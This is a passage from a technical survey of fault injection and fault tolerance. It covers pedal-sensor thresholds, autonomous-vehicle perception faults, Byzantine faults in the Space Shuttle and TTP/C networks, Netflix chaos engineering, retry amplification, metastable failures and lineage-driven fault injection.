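A lower threshold would catch the missed offset, but it would also make the unit cut power when nothing is wrong, because two healthy sensors never agree exactly. A driver who loses power while overtaking may be in more danger than one with a slightly inaccurate pedal. The system therefore has to pass two tests. In the first, the tester injects a dangerous fault and checks that the system reacts in time. In the second, the tester runs the system with healthy sensors under difficult conditions, such as vibration or rapid pedal movements, and checks that it does not intervene.

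A simple model shows how the two tests conflict. Suppose the difference between the healthy sensors varies randomly around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each comparison is independent of the last. If $p$ is the chance that one comparison exceeds the threshold, the average number of comparisons before five successive mismatches is

$$\frac{p^{-5} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

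At 100 comparisons a second, this gives the average time to a false reaction. For the other test, an 8-point offset is assumed to be dangerous. The reaction takes 20 ms of the 100 ms allowed, which leaves time for eight comparisons in the worst case. If each comparison has a chance $q$ of exceeding the threshold once the offset is present, the chance of five mismatches in a row among the eight is $q^5(4 - 3q)$.

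| Threshold (points) | Average time to a false reaction | Chance of reacting to the 8-point offset in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 99% |
| 4 | 15 hours | 95% |
| 5 | 9,500 hours | 85% |
| 6 | 19 million hours | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 reduces missed or late reactions from 15% to 5%, but a healthy car then loses power every 15 hours on average. Even 9,500 hours is probably too short, because in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each run for an hour a day, about ten would lose power every day. Real sensors would probably do worse, because a disagreement between them tends to last from one comparison to the next.

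In this model, noise also sometimes pushes the difference over the limit, so the 4.9-point offset no longer passes indefinitely. The unit reacts to it after about 0.7 seconds on average, which is still far too late if an error of that size is dangerous.

Changing the number of required mismatches again mostly trades false reactions for late ones. With a threshold of 4 and seven mismatches instead of five, the average time to a false reaction is about 7,200 hours and the chance of reacting in time is 87%, close to the result for a threshold of 5 and five mismatches. Better sensors reduce both problems. With a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, a threshold of 5 would give a timely reaction in 99.7% of cases and practically no false reactions.

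A good result on injected faults therefore means little unless the same software, with the same settings, also passes the test with healthy sensors. A team that reported only the results for injected faults could set the threshold at 3 and claim 99%.

### Self-driving software

Self-driving software has a much larger version of the same problem. Its perception stage turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of nearby objects, which a later stage uses to plan and control the car's movements. A false description may be entirely plausible, such as one that includes a vehicle of normal size and speed where there is no vehicle.

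Early tools injected these faults in simulation. AVFI (2018) disturbed the sensors, the inputs to neural networks and other parts of the driving software. DriveFI (2019) added a statistical model that predicted which faults would be dangerous in which traffic situations. DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the description of the surroundings that perception passed to control, so the tests did not depend on a particular sensor or neural network. They ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with a fault, in which cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in an object's direction and delayed information all significantly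 raised the odds of a collision. Phantom objects did too, which is evidence that false alarms can also be dangerous. A drift in objects' positions along a straight line did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, but it did reduce the smallest distance to another vehicle, a loss of safety margin that a test counting only crashes would have missed.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected faults at an earlier stage, into the sensor data. They tested Baidu's Apollo software, which combines cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They generated 100 traffic scenarios for each of 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults, and counted a safety violation only if Apollo had completed the same scenario safely without the fault. Violations included collisions,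 traffic offences, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination.

A tilted camera caused an average of 0.6 violations per 100 scenarios, and a tilted LiDAR caused 95. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's reliance on LiDAR for the position of obstacles. Accurate LiDAR data can make up for a misaligned camera, but the camera cannot make up for wrong LiDAR distances. Colour errors were rarer. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red ones and stop, and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive on.

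The figure of 95 means that some tilt of the LiDAR caused a violation in almost every scenario, not that a tilted LiDAR causes a violation 95% of the time. For each fault, a search algorithm adjusted details such as the angle of tilt, favouring versions that brought the car closer to a collision or pushed it further off its normal path. Choosing the details at random produced fewer violations. The result does not establish how often a harmful tilt would occur on the road.

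Tian and colleagues then reproduced some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, moved the LiDAR by hand and impaired both sensors at once with a bright light. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, about 80% with the misplaced or tilted LiDAR, and 92% with the bright light.

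Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a step between simulation and a real car. The driving software runs on its real onboard computer while a simulator supplies the road and the sensor data. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of this kind in which the software lost some of its camera frames. The car completed 97% of its overtaking runs with 1% of frames missing, but 55% with 10% missing. When it only had to follow another vehicle, it completed 94% of runs with 10% missing, so a single figure for tolerance to lost frames would hide the difference between manoeuvres.

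Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write the faulty scenarios, which engineers usually write by hand. Overtaking was again the most sensitive manoeuvre in the generated tests, though the completion rate with 10% of frames missing was 62% instead of 55%. They estimate that the model cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, however, the total time falls only from 440 hours to 203, because each run still takes 12 minutes on the test bench.

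## Badly timed and contradictory messages on shared networks

The plausibility checks in the previous section test a signal at one receiver. When several computers share a network, one message can pass the check at some receivers and fail it at others, and the computers then disagree about what the sender sent. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defines a Byzantine fault as one that presents different symptoms to different observers, and a Byzantine failure as a system's loss of agreement because of such a fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some may be traitors, but in hardware a worn component is enough to cause such a fault.

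### A cracked diode and four healthy computers

On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into the Space Shuttle Discovery for mission STS-124. Its four main computers received the same data over shared buses similar to MIL-STD-1553 and voted out any computer whose data did not match the rest. As Bergin (2008) reported in *STS-124*, computer 4 received bad data and the others voted it out. Three seconds later, the same thing happened to computer 2. Engineers switched both off and read a status register in the input unit they suspected. Reading it made computer 3 disagree with computer 1, so no two computers still agreed.

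All four computers were healthy. NASA's *Test Stories* traces the event to a cracked diode in the input unit. The crack ran across the path of the current, which made the diode behave like a capacitor, a component that takes time to charge. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* shows the resulting signal on an oscilloscope. The first bits of each message are weak, and later bits grow stronger as the diode charges.

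A digital receiver compares the incoming voltage with a threshold and reads a 1 or a 0. The threshold differs from one receiver to the next and shifts with temperature and supply voltage. A normal signal is far enough from the threshold that this doesn't matter, but one computer can read a half-strength bit as a 1 while another reads it as a 0. NASA infers from the symptoms that computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver and so lost bits first. As the crack widened, the signal got worse and computer 2 lost bits too.

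An error check does not reliably prevent receivers from accepting different data from the same message. Suppose one data bit and the parity bit are both halfway between 0 and 1, and one receiver reads both as 0 while another reads both as 1. Changing two bits leaves the parity correct, so both receivers accept the word but get different data. Longer checksums make this less likely, but *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes* (2009) explains that they do not rule it out.

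### Why four computers were not enough

The Shuttle's vote treated any computer that disagreed with the others as broken. This could deal with a broken computer, but when the fault was in the sender, the vote removed healthy computers one at a time, starting with the one whose receiver was least sensitive. A fifth or sixth computer would only have added more receivers with slightly different thresholds. Driscoll concludes that no amount of redundancy is enough without protection against Byzantine faults, and he doubts that switching to the Shuttle's separately designed backup would have helped.

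The usual protection is a second exchange of messages, in which each computer sends the others what it received before any of them acts on it. Suppose computers 1, 2 and 3 receive the value 20 and computer 4 receives an error. After the exchange, all four hold the same list (20, 20, 20, error). They apply the same majority rule and all use 20, and no computer is voted out. If two receive the value and two do not, there is no majority, but all four still hold the same list and can use the same default.

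This method has a minimum size. With one sender and two receivers, a receiver that got 20 may hear from the other that it got 30. It cannot tell whether the sender sent two different values or the other receiver is misreporting. Rushby (2001), in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, gives the general result. To reach exact agreement despite $a$ components that may fail in any way at all, a system without digital signatures needs at least

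$$n = 3a + 1$$

independent components and $a + 1$ rounds of communication. For one fault, that means four components and two rounds. NASA accordingly says that the Shuttle had enough computers to tolerate the fault, and blames the design of the software that detected and isolated faults.

Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes a similar problem on an airliner in service to the Byzantine generals problem. On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost its three primary flight control computers during a landing at Taipei and came to a halt with ten metres of runway left.

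### How TTP/C keeps its nodes in agreement

The most thorough fault-injection work on this problem concerns TTP/C, a network protocol from the Vienna University of Technology. Its designers meant it for cars that have no mechanical link between the controls and the brakes or steering, and it was later also used in aircraft because of its low cost. Each computer, or node, on the network has a controller chip that runs the protocol.

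TTP/C divides time into repeating rounds of slots. A fixed schedule, stored in every controller, gives each node its own slot, in which it sends its message (a frame) on two parallel channels. Receivers can identify the sender from the time alone. This requires closely matched clocks, so each node compares the arrival times of frames with the schedule. It takes the last four differences, discards the largest and the smallest so that one badly wrong clock cannot desynchronize the others, and corrects its clock by the average of the remaining two.

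A bus guardian blocks a node's transmissions outside its time slot. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2003) reports that fault injection into an earlier prototype showed that one was needed, because a faulty node could otherwise transmit constantly and drown out the other nodes.

The nodes also have to agree on which of them are working. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) gives the example of a braking command that the two left wheels accept and the two right wheels reject, so that the car turns instead of slowing in a straight line. To prevent such disagreements, every controller keeps a membership list with one flag per node and marks the sender of any invalid frame as inactive. The sender uses its own list in calculating each frame's checksum, so the frame fails the check at any node with a different list.

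The last safeguard is clique avoidance. A clique is a group of nodes with the same membership list. Before each transmission, a controller compares the number of valid frames it received in the last round with the number of invalid or missing ones. If the valid frames are not in the majority, the controller treats itself as part of a minority clique and stops. Blanc, Bonastre and Gil explain in *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection* that the nodes in the majority stay connected and the rest disconnect.

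### A message sent slightly too early

Every controller accepts frames only within a short window around the scheduled time, as measured by its own clock. In a hypothetical example, the window opens 10 microseconds before the scheduled time. A node whose clock is 1 microsecond fast opens its window 11 microseconds before the true time, and a node whose clock is 1 microsecond slow opens it 9 microseconds before. Both nodes are within specification, but the fast one accepts a frame that arrives exactly 10 microseconds early and the slow one rejects it.

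Engineers call this a slightly-off-specification fault. A frame that is a whole millisecond early would do less harm, because every node would reject it and mark its sender as inactive.

Suppose a cluster has five nodes that transmit in the order A, B, C, D, E, and A sends a frame slightly too early. B and C have fast clocks and accept it, while D and E have slow clocks, reject it and mark A as inactive. When B and C transmit, their checksums include a membership list with A in it, so D and E reject their frames as well. By the time D is due to transmit, it has received one valid frame in the last round, from E, and three invalid ones, so it stops. E has then received three invalid frames and nothing from D, so it stops too. The fault has removed two healthy nodes from the network but not A, the only faulty one.

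D and E can restart and rejoin if A's clock has recovered. Otherwise, A's next early frame may separate B from C in the same way.

*Fault Injection for TTA*, a European project that ran from 2000 to 2002, tested TTA controllers with several injection methods at universities in Austria, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Spain. In one set of laboratory experiments, the researchers exposed a first-generation controller chip to heavy ions from a radioactive source, which flipped bits at random in its registers and memory. NASA reports several Byzantine system failures in many thousands of runs, most of them involving slightly mistimed frames. In several runs, the faulty chip kept transmitting and repeatedly divided the remaining nodes until the system failed. Researchers later reproduced these effects with software injection, which helped trace them to corrupted timing registers and instructions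 in the controller's memory.

According to NASA, TTP/C's clock algorithm alone would have tolerated the mistimed frames. But it relied on the membership service to determine which clocks to use, and that service had already split the network.

### Shutdowns caused by the counting rules

In *Experiences during the Experimental Validation of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Blanc, Gracia and Gil (2004) tested the same controllers in two other ways. They injected faults into a simulation of the chip's circuits, where they could reach any internal signal, and into the pins of real chips. They wanted to know whether a faulty node either works correctly or falls silent, without disturbing the others.

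In the simulated first-generation controller, the researchers injected 3,000 faults into the protocol control unit and its instruction register, and 2,000 into the units that handle checksums and timing. Each fault began at a random moment in the first round and lasted between half a slot and a full slot. The researchers compared every run with a fault-free one. They then repeated the tests on the second-generation controller, with 1,000 faults in each of three units, spread over the first two rounds. In the table, an activated error is a fault that changed something inside the simulated chip.

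| Unit | First controller: activated errors | Of these, failures | Second controller: activated errors | Of these, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol control | 38.17% | 1.14% | Not tested | – |
| Instruction register | 38.10% | 2.36% | 18.3–18.4% | 0 |
| Checksum | 37.15% | 2.56% | 14.8% | 0 |
| Timing | 39.15% | 1.28% | 60.6% | 0 |

This is four to ten failures for every 1,000 faults injected into the first controller. The rate is low, but in each failure one temporary fault in one node silenced the entire cluster.

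The researchers traced the failures to the clique-avoidance rule. In their schedule, the first node sent its first frame on only one of the two channels, so there was no second copy. A fault during that slot gave the frame a wrong checksum, and every node correctly rejected it. But the manufacturer, TTTech, had implemented the rule incorrectly, so all the nodes shut down if the first frame was invalid. The nodes all received the same bad frame and agreed that it was bad, so this was not a Byzantine fault.

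TTTech corrected the rule in the second controller, and the failures disappeared. At the first controller's failure rates, the roughly 940 activated errors in the second would have produced about 16 failures, or about eight if only faults in the first round could trigger the bug. Finding none by chance would be very unlikely in either case. The new controller could still have rarer failures, because the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

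There were more experiments on real chips. On the first controller, they included 3,726 effective injections in the bus connections, 7,432 in the interface between the controller and its host computer, 12,342 in the lines to the memory that holds the schedule, and 859 in the reset line. On the second, there were 7,283 in the bus connections, 1,000 in the guardian's clock, and more than 10,000 in the host interface.

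One group of these faults corrupted the signal that the host regularly sends its controller to confirm that it is still running. The controller detected the problem and stopped transmitting, as the specification required, but it did not send the interrupt that should have reported the reason to the host. The simulation reproduced this defect, which suggests that the designers could have found it before making the chip.

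Other faults corrupted data on its way from the host to the controller. The controller then calculated a valid checksum over the wrong data and sent the frame on time. Blanc, Bonastre and Gil found that, when the application had no check of its own, such errors went undetected 55% of the time if the fault held a data line at 0 and 12% of the time if it held the line at 1. Agreement among the nodes does not expose these errors, because all the nodes have the same wrong value.

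Blanc, Bonastre and Gil found a second error in the counting. In 3,000 experiments with a single fault at the pins, the network stayed consistent. They then injected faults that affected both channels, and short stray pulses just before a frame was due. Nodes whose windows had already opened received both the pulse and the frame, and the first controller counted them as two invalid frames. Other nodes received only the frame. In a cluster of four, each node listens to three slots per round, so one disturbed slot could produce a tie of two valid frames against two invalid ones. A tie is not a majority, so the node stops, and its silence then counts against the next node. In the tests, all four nodes shut down one after another. The second controller counts at most one invalid frame per slot, so the same disturbance gives two valid frames and one invalid one.

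### Bus and star

Correcting the counting does not stop a mistimed frame from reaching the nodes. On a bus, every node connects to the same two cables, and the bus guardian sits next to the controller it supervises. In the TTP/C chips, the guardian and controller shared a piece of silicon and a power supply. Rushby points out that a guardian can credibly correct marginal signals only if it has its own power supply, because a power fault is the most likely cause of weak signals.

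A star layout moves the guardian to a central hub that all frames pass through. The hub has its own clock and power supply. It can block a frame sent outside its slot and restore a weak signal to full strength, so all receivers get the same signal. Because one hub serves all the nodes, designers can afford a better guardian. But a hub is a single point of failure, so a star needs two, one per channel.

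Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, took the software and heavy-ion injections that had spread errors from one node to others on a bus and repeated them on a star, where no errors spread. Because the injections were the same, this is good evidence that the layout explains the difference.

Kopetz summarises the results of several projects as a ratio between nodes that fell silent when they failed and nodes that did something else. The ratio was about 50 to 1 without any detector for timing errors, and about 1,000 to 1 with a guardian beside each node. With a central guardian, the researchers had not yet observed a node that failed without falling silent.

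A ratio of 1,000 to 1 may not be good enough for a large fleet. Kopetz's planning figure allows each node up to one failure without silence per 100,000 hours, which would permit ten a day among 100,000 cars with ten nodes each, driven for an hour a day. Engineers sometimes dismiss Byzantine faults as something that never happens in practice, but a designer who has never seen a fault has little reason to think it cannot occur. Driscoll points out that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while critical systems are often required to run for between ten million and a billion hours between failures.

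### Middle-value selectors that block different inputs

Sensors that measure the same quantity rarely give identical readings, so a system cannot rely on a majority vote to choose one. A common solution is a middle-value selector, which takes three readings and passes on the middle one. A single wild reading is always the highest or the lowest, so the selector never passes it on.

A plain selector can fail if a second sensor goes wrong, so designers often add a fault detector that compares each input with the selector's last output. If an input is too far from that output, the detector replaces it with a neutral value, usually the middle of the sensor's range. NASA shows how the detector can make healthy selectors disagree when they do not sample at exactly the same moment.

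NASA gives the argument without numbers, but suppose the neutral value is 0, the permitted distance is 5, and a blocked input stays blocked. Sensor 1 reads 4.9, sensor 3 reads −4.9, and sensor 2 is falling slowly through 0. When sensor 2 reads exactly 0, it is the middle value, and all three sensors are within the permitted distance of it.

Selector P samples sensor 2 slightly early and reads 0.2. Sensor 3 is now 5.1 away from that reading, so P blocks sensor 3. Selector Q samples sensor 2 slightly late and reads −0.2. Sensor 1 is 5.1 away from that reading, so Q blocks sensor 1. The two selectors' outputs are still almost equal, so nothing looks wrong.

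Sensor 2 then falls to −3. The inputs and outputs are now as follows:

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector P | 4.9 | −3 | 0 (blocked) | 0 |
| Selector Q | 0 (blocked) | −3 | −4.9 | −3 |

If sensor 2 falls below −4.9, the outputs are 0 and −4.9. A third selector that sampled at exactly 0 would have blocked neither input at first. A two-way split persists, though NASA considers a lasting three-way split highly unlikely.

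No component in this example has failed. The sensor readings differ by an amount the designers decided to tolerate, and the selectors work as designed. The problem appears only when at least two selectors run together and the tester varies the delay between their samples, so testing one selector at a time would never reveal it, even with thousands of injected faults.

### When the protection does the damage

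In the Shuttle, TTP/C and the selectors, most of the harm came from a mechanism meant to contain faults. NASA advises looking less at the physical event, such as a cracked diode, and more at the badly designed detection and recovery that followed it. Rushby cites flight tests, documented by Mackall and colleagues, in which every observed failure came from bugs in the fault-tolerance mechanisms. The bugs arose from the difficulty of coordinating computers that worked from slightly different sensor readings.

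Removing the mechanisms would not be an improvement, because without a membership rule the nodes in a braking system could keep running with conflicting information about which brakes were available. Rushby calls TTP/C's clique avoidance "Draconian" because it can expel healthy nodes, but he accepts this trade-off because it keeps the remaining nodes consistent with fewer messages and connections than full agreement would need. The harm depends on how quickly the expelled nodes return. Rushby says they may rejoin in the next round, but in reset experiments by Blanc, Bonastre and Gil, only 4 in every 1,500 nodes did so within one round. The researchers recommend duplicating any node with a critical function.

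Driscoll prefers mechanisms in which a unit shuts itself down to those in which others vote it out. Self-shutdown is not enough on its own, since TTP/C nodes also shut themselves down, and did so because of frames from elsewhere. Driscoll specifically recommends a design in which two processors do the same work, compare results and stop if they differ. The Boeing 777 uses such pairs on SAFEbus, the bus inside the computer system that runs its cockpit displays. The two processors in each pair also guard each other's access to the bus. Rushby found no recorded failures of SAFEbus in service by 2001, but put the cost at a few hundred dollars per node, which is a lot for a car.

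Fault injection can expose these weaknesses, and an accidental injection had already exposed one in the Shuttle. Some two decades before STS-124, a technician in a laboratory fitted resistors of the wrong value to the end of a data bus. The signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, which was strong where two of the computers connected to the bus and weak where the other two did. NASA therefore already had an example of a single bus fault splitting four healthy computers two against two.

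To look for such splits, a tester has to give different receivers different versions of one message. An injector that alters a frame for every receiver, as Sandia's device does when it sits next to the sender, can do this only by making the signal marginal. Blanc, Bonastre and Gil instead held the receiving lines of two nodes at 0 while a third node received the frame intact. In those tests, the protocol resolved the disagreement by forcing a clean restart. For timing faults, Blanc, Gracia and Gil recommend injecting at the edges of the transmission window, where small differences between clocks determine which nodes accept the frame.

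## Chaos engineering in distributed software

A TTP/C cluster has a fixed schedule and a handful of nodes, so researchers could build a complete one in a laboratory. Large online services are much harder to copy. Netflix runs on thousands of servers as a collection of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) report in *Chaos Engineering* that Netflix engineers push new code and change settings hundreds of times a day, and that they cannot reproduce the whole system for a test. Even a complete copy would differ from the live service, partly because simulated customers do not behave like real ones.

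Some failures appear only when several services interact. In one case at Netflix, an overloaded server responded more and more slowly, and a program that depended on it kept adding requests to an unlimited queue until the program ran out of memory. In another, a cache mistakenly stored a service's temporary error and returned it to everyone who later made the same request. A team that tests only its own service is unlikely to find either problem. Netflix and other large companies therefore run controlled fault experiments on the live service, a practice they call chaos engineering.

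### From stopping machines to failing single requests

Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. It was meant to make engineers design services that survive the loss of a machine, and Basiri and colleagues say that Netflix engineers now do so routinely. Chaos Kong, a larger monthly exercise, simulates the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region. Netflix cannot switch a region off, so it redirects customers to other regions as if one had failed and watches what happens.

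Stopping a machine disrupts every request on it and is a clumsy way to test how one service handles another's failure. Netflix's failure injection testing (FIT) instead targets individual requests. The server that first receives a request can add an instruction to the request's header, such as "fail calls to the ratings service", which is then passed along with the request from one service to the next. When a service handling that request tries to call the ratings service, a shared software library reads the instruction and returns an error instead of making the call. Other requests on the same machine proceed normally, so the tester controls which customers the fault affects.

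FIT depends on Java libraries that Netflix's services share. A change to those libraries can take months to reach every service, and programs in other languages need their own versions. *Gremlin* (Heorhiadi, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by altering the messages between services at the network layer, as MCP-Injector later did between agents and tools. Developers of a business application used Gremlin to find previously unknown bugs in their failure-handling code without modifying the application.

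### One experiment from start to finish

Netflix later built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to run such tests. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Automating chaos experiments in production* with the example of bookmarks, a service that stores where a viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fails, a substitute response, called a fallback, should still let the viewer watch the film, though perhaps from the beginning.

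The experiment begins with a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many video streams start each second, because this number follows a predictable daily pattern and drops when customers cannot watch. Processor load is a poor measure because it can rise without customers noticing. The engineers then predict that a failure of bookmarks will not reduce the number of stream starts.

Suppose the service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. ChAP creates two small copies of it in the live system, each with two servers and the same settings as the original. It randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and another 1% to an experimental group. Requests from the control group go to the first copy, while those from the experimental group go to the second and carry the note that makes calls to bookmarks fail. The control group serves as a matched clean run. It needs its own new servers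 because a freshly started pair may behave differently from the original 180 even without a fault.

While the fault is active, a monitor counts successful and failed stream starts in both groups and reports every second. Netflix built this monitor because its ordinary measurements arrive about five minutes late, which is too slow if customers are suffering. ChAP stops the experiment if the experimental group does much worse than the control group. Otherwise, it lets the experiment finish, removes the fault and the extra servers, and runs a full statistical comparison of the groups that also covers response times, error rates and processor load.

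ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving customers out of a region in trouble.

Small groups protect customers, but they also limit what an experiment can detect. If each group produces $N$ independent stream starts, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2N}$. For a fault that prevents a fraction $f$ of starts to exceed two standard deviations, the experiment needs

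$$fN > 2\sqrt{2N}, \quad \text{or} \quad N > \frac{8}{f^2}.$$

Detecting a 5% loss requires 3,200 starts per group, and detecting a 0.5% loss requires 320,000. At an assumed ten starts per second in each group, the first takes about five minutes and the second almost nine hours, which is longer than the daily period in which ChAP runs experiments.

A fault that stops playback on one uncommon brand of television could easily fall into the second category. Netflix could include more owners of that brand in the experiment, but it has been reluctant to expose them to more risk. Counting errors instead of successes makes small problems easier to see, but a single device that fails repeatedly can then distort the result. The engineers had to substantially raise the error threshold for automatically stopping an experiment to prevent false alarms.

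### Slow replies

A service that sends a request and gets no reply cannot tell whether the other service has failed or is just slow. It can only set a timeout and act when the time runs out. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, conjecture that testers could address most bugs in fault-tolerance code by injecting only delay at the boundaries between components. They reason that developers can check the response to an explicit error or a corrupted reply with a small test of one component, whereas delay is difficult to test and the code that handles it seldom runs.

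Delay can also do more damage than an outright failure. A service that gets an immediate error can switch to its fallback and move on to other work, but a call waiting for a slow reply occupies one of the program's limited number of threads, each of which handles one call at a time. The library that Netflix used for fallbacks gave each kind of call ten threads by default. Ten threads can complete 200 calls a second if each call takes 50 milliseconds, but only about 11 if each takes 900 milliseconds.

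ChAP found a problem of this kind by adding about 900 milliseconds of delay to one call. All the threads became busy, and for a time the library served the fallback without trying the call. The timeout was far longer than 99% of normal replies took, so the remedy was to shorten it. With a timeout of 200 milliseconds, ten threads would get through at least 50 calls a second, however slow the other service became.

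ChAP's automatic experiments test a connection with an immediate error, a delay just below the timeout, and a delay just above it. The shorter delay tests whether the caller can cope with replies that arrive just before the timeout, and the longer one tests whether the timeout and the fallback work.

### How retries multiply load

After a timeout, a service often sends the request again. Retrying helps when the fault is brief, but it adds work for a service that may already be overloaded. Suppose service A calls B, B calls C, and A and B each make up to three attempts. If C fails completely, A calls B three times and B calls C three times for each of those calls, so C receives nine calls instead of one.

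Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, put the load on C at about nine times normal even when C fails only half its requests. That is too high if the failures are independent. B would make 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 calls on average and give up only one time in eight, so A would rarely retry and the load on C would roughly double. However, the extra load could make C fail more often, which would cause more retries and push the load towards nine times normal.

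Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, each with twice the capacity it normally needed. During a network fault that affected three of the services, allowing up to three retries per call reduced the share of successful requests from 55.4% to 41.5%. This happened even though the retries followed the usual advice to wait longer each time and randomise the wait. Peak load rose by only 34% because full queues rejected the excess, but the retries took queue places that new requests could have used. A retry budget, which limits retries to a share of normal traffic and shrinks when failures increase, kept the success rate at 54.9%.

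Many developers do not follow even the usual advice about retries. Of 113 retry settings that Mehan and Saluja found in 23 open-source Python projects, 35 had no delay between attempts and only one had a randomised delay.

Retries can also keep an overload going after its cause has disappeared. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, from clients that wait four steps before trying again. If a short surge leaves more than 140 requests in the queue, and the server takes them in order, each new request waits more than four steps. The clients then resend their requests while the server is still processing the abandoned ones. Even if clients send each request only twice, 60 arrive per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. Without retries, the server would clear the 140 requests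 in 28 steps. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes these metastable failures as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

An experiment on 1% of users is unlikely to reveal this problem, because even if those users' requests to a shared service triple, its total load rises by only 2%. *RetryGuard* (2025) finds that retry traffic increases sharply once load passes capacity, so a good result at half load is weak evidence of how the system will behave when overloaded. Testers have to raise the load as well as inject the fault, and they have to keep measuring after they remove the fault.

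### Choosing faults from successful runs

A service with 100 points at which a fault could occur has $2^{100}$ possible combinations of faults. Random selection wastes most experiments on combinations that could not do any harm. In *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) instead start from a successful run and use its lineage, the record of the messages and data that produced the result, to work out which faults could have prevented that result.

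Suppose a system can reach a correct result through messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, or through $m_1$ and $m_3$. To prevent the result, the tester has to break both routes, which means dropping at least one message from each. If $d_i$ stands for "drop $m_i$", the condition is

$$(d_1 \lor d_2) \land (d_1 \lor d_3).$$

The only minimal solutions are to drop $\{m_1\}$ or $\{m_2, m_3\}$, so two experiments are enough. Of the other five ways to drop one or more of the three messages, two (dropping only $m_2$ or only $m_3$) leave a route open, and three drop $m_1$ together with messages that no longer matter.

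The tester now drops $m_1$. If the result does not appear, the experiment has found a bug. But the system may recover, say by getting the answer from a backup server in message $m_4$. That message is a third route, and the condition becomes

$$(d_1 \lor d_2) \land (d_1 \lor d_3) \land d_4.$$

The next candidates are $\{m_1, m_4\}$ and $\{m_2, m_3, m_4\}$. The process continues until an experiment breaks the system or no candidates remain. Each experiment either finds a bug or reveals a route that rules out some later experiments.

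Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein's program, Molly, found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems. For the other seven systems, it established that no bug existed within the limits of the test. Those limits include the inputs, the length of the run and the kinds of fault allowed. The result can depend on which faults are allowed. For example, Molly tested a broadcast protocol in which each computer forwards a new message once to all the others. The protocol is correct if computers can crash but the network never loses a message. When the test also allowed lost messages, Molly broke the protocol immediately, because the computers never resent a message.

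Molly only works on programs in a specialised research language, so Netflix could not use it directly. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) replaced the detailed lineage with records of which services took part in answering each request. These records do not list the available fallbacks, which do not run when everything works, so the researchers discovered them through experiments. For instance, when they disabled a cache needed to start the Netflix application, other services rebuilt the missing list of films, and the new record showed which ones.

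The researchers also could not repeat a customer's request under different faults, since the live system was always changing, so they treated requests that used the same set of services as repetitions of one another. They trained a classifier to predict that set when a request arrived. They relied on customers' devices to report whether a request had succeeded, because servers sometimes returned a success code when the customer saw an error. Some faults also disabled this reporting, so the researchers treated missing reports as failures. They counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

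Starting the application involved dozens of services and hundreds of possible failure points, and an exhaustive test would have needed roughly $2^{100}$ experiments. The method finished after slightly fewer than 200. It found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching, several of which required a combination of faults. This is strong evidence that the method chooses experiments well, but Molly's guarantee does not apply because the records were coarser and the services kept changing between experiments.

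### Bad error handling in production failures

Many of the faults chaos engineers look for are in error-handling code. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014) provides the best-known evidence of how much harm these faults do. It examines 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Of the failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

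In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. The catastrophic ones break down as follows:

| Cause | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system in response to too wide a range of errors | 8% |
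| The code contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| Other faulty handling that any test running the code would have exposed | 23% |
| More complex mistakes in handling | 34% |
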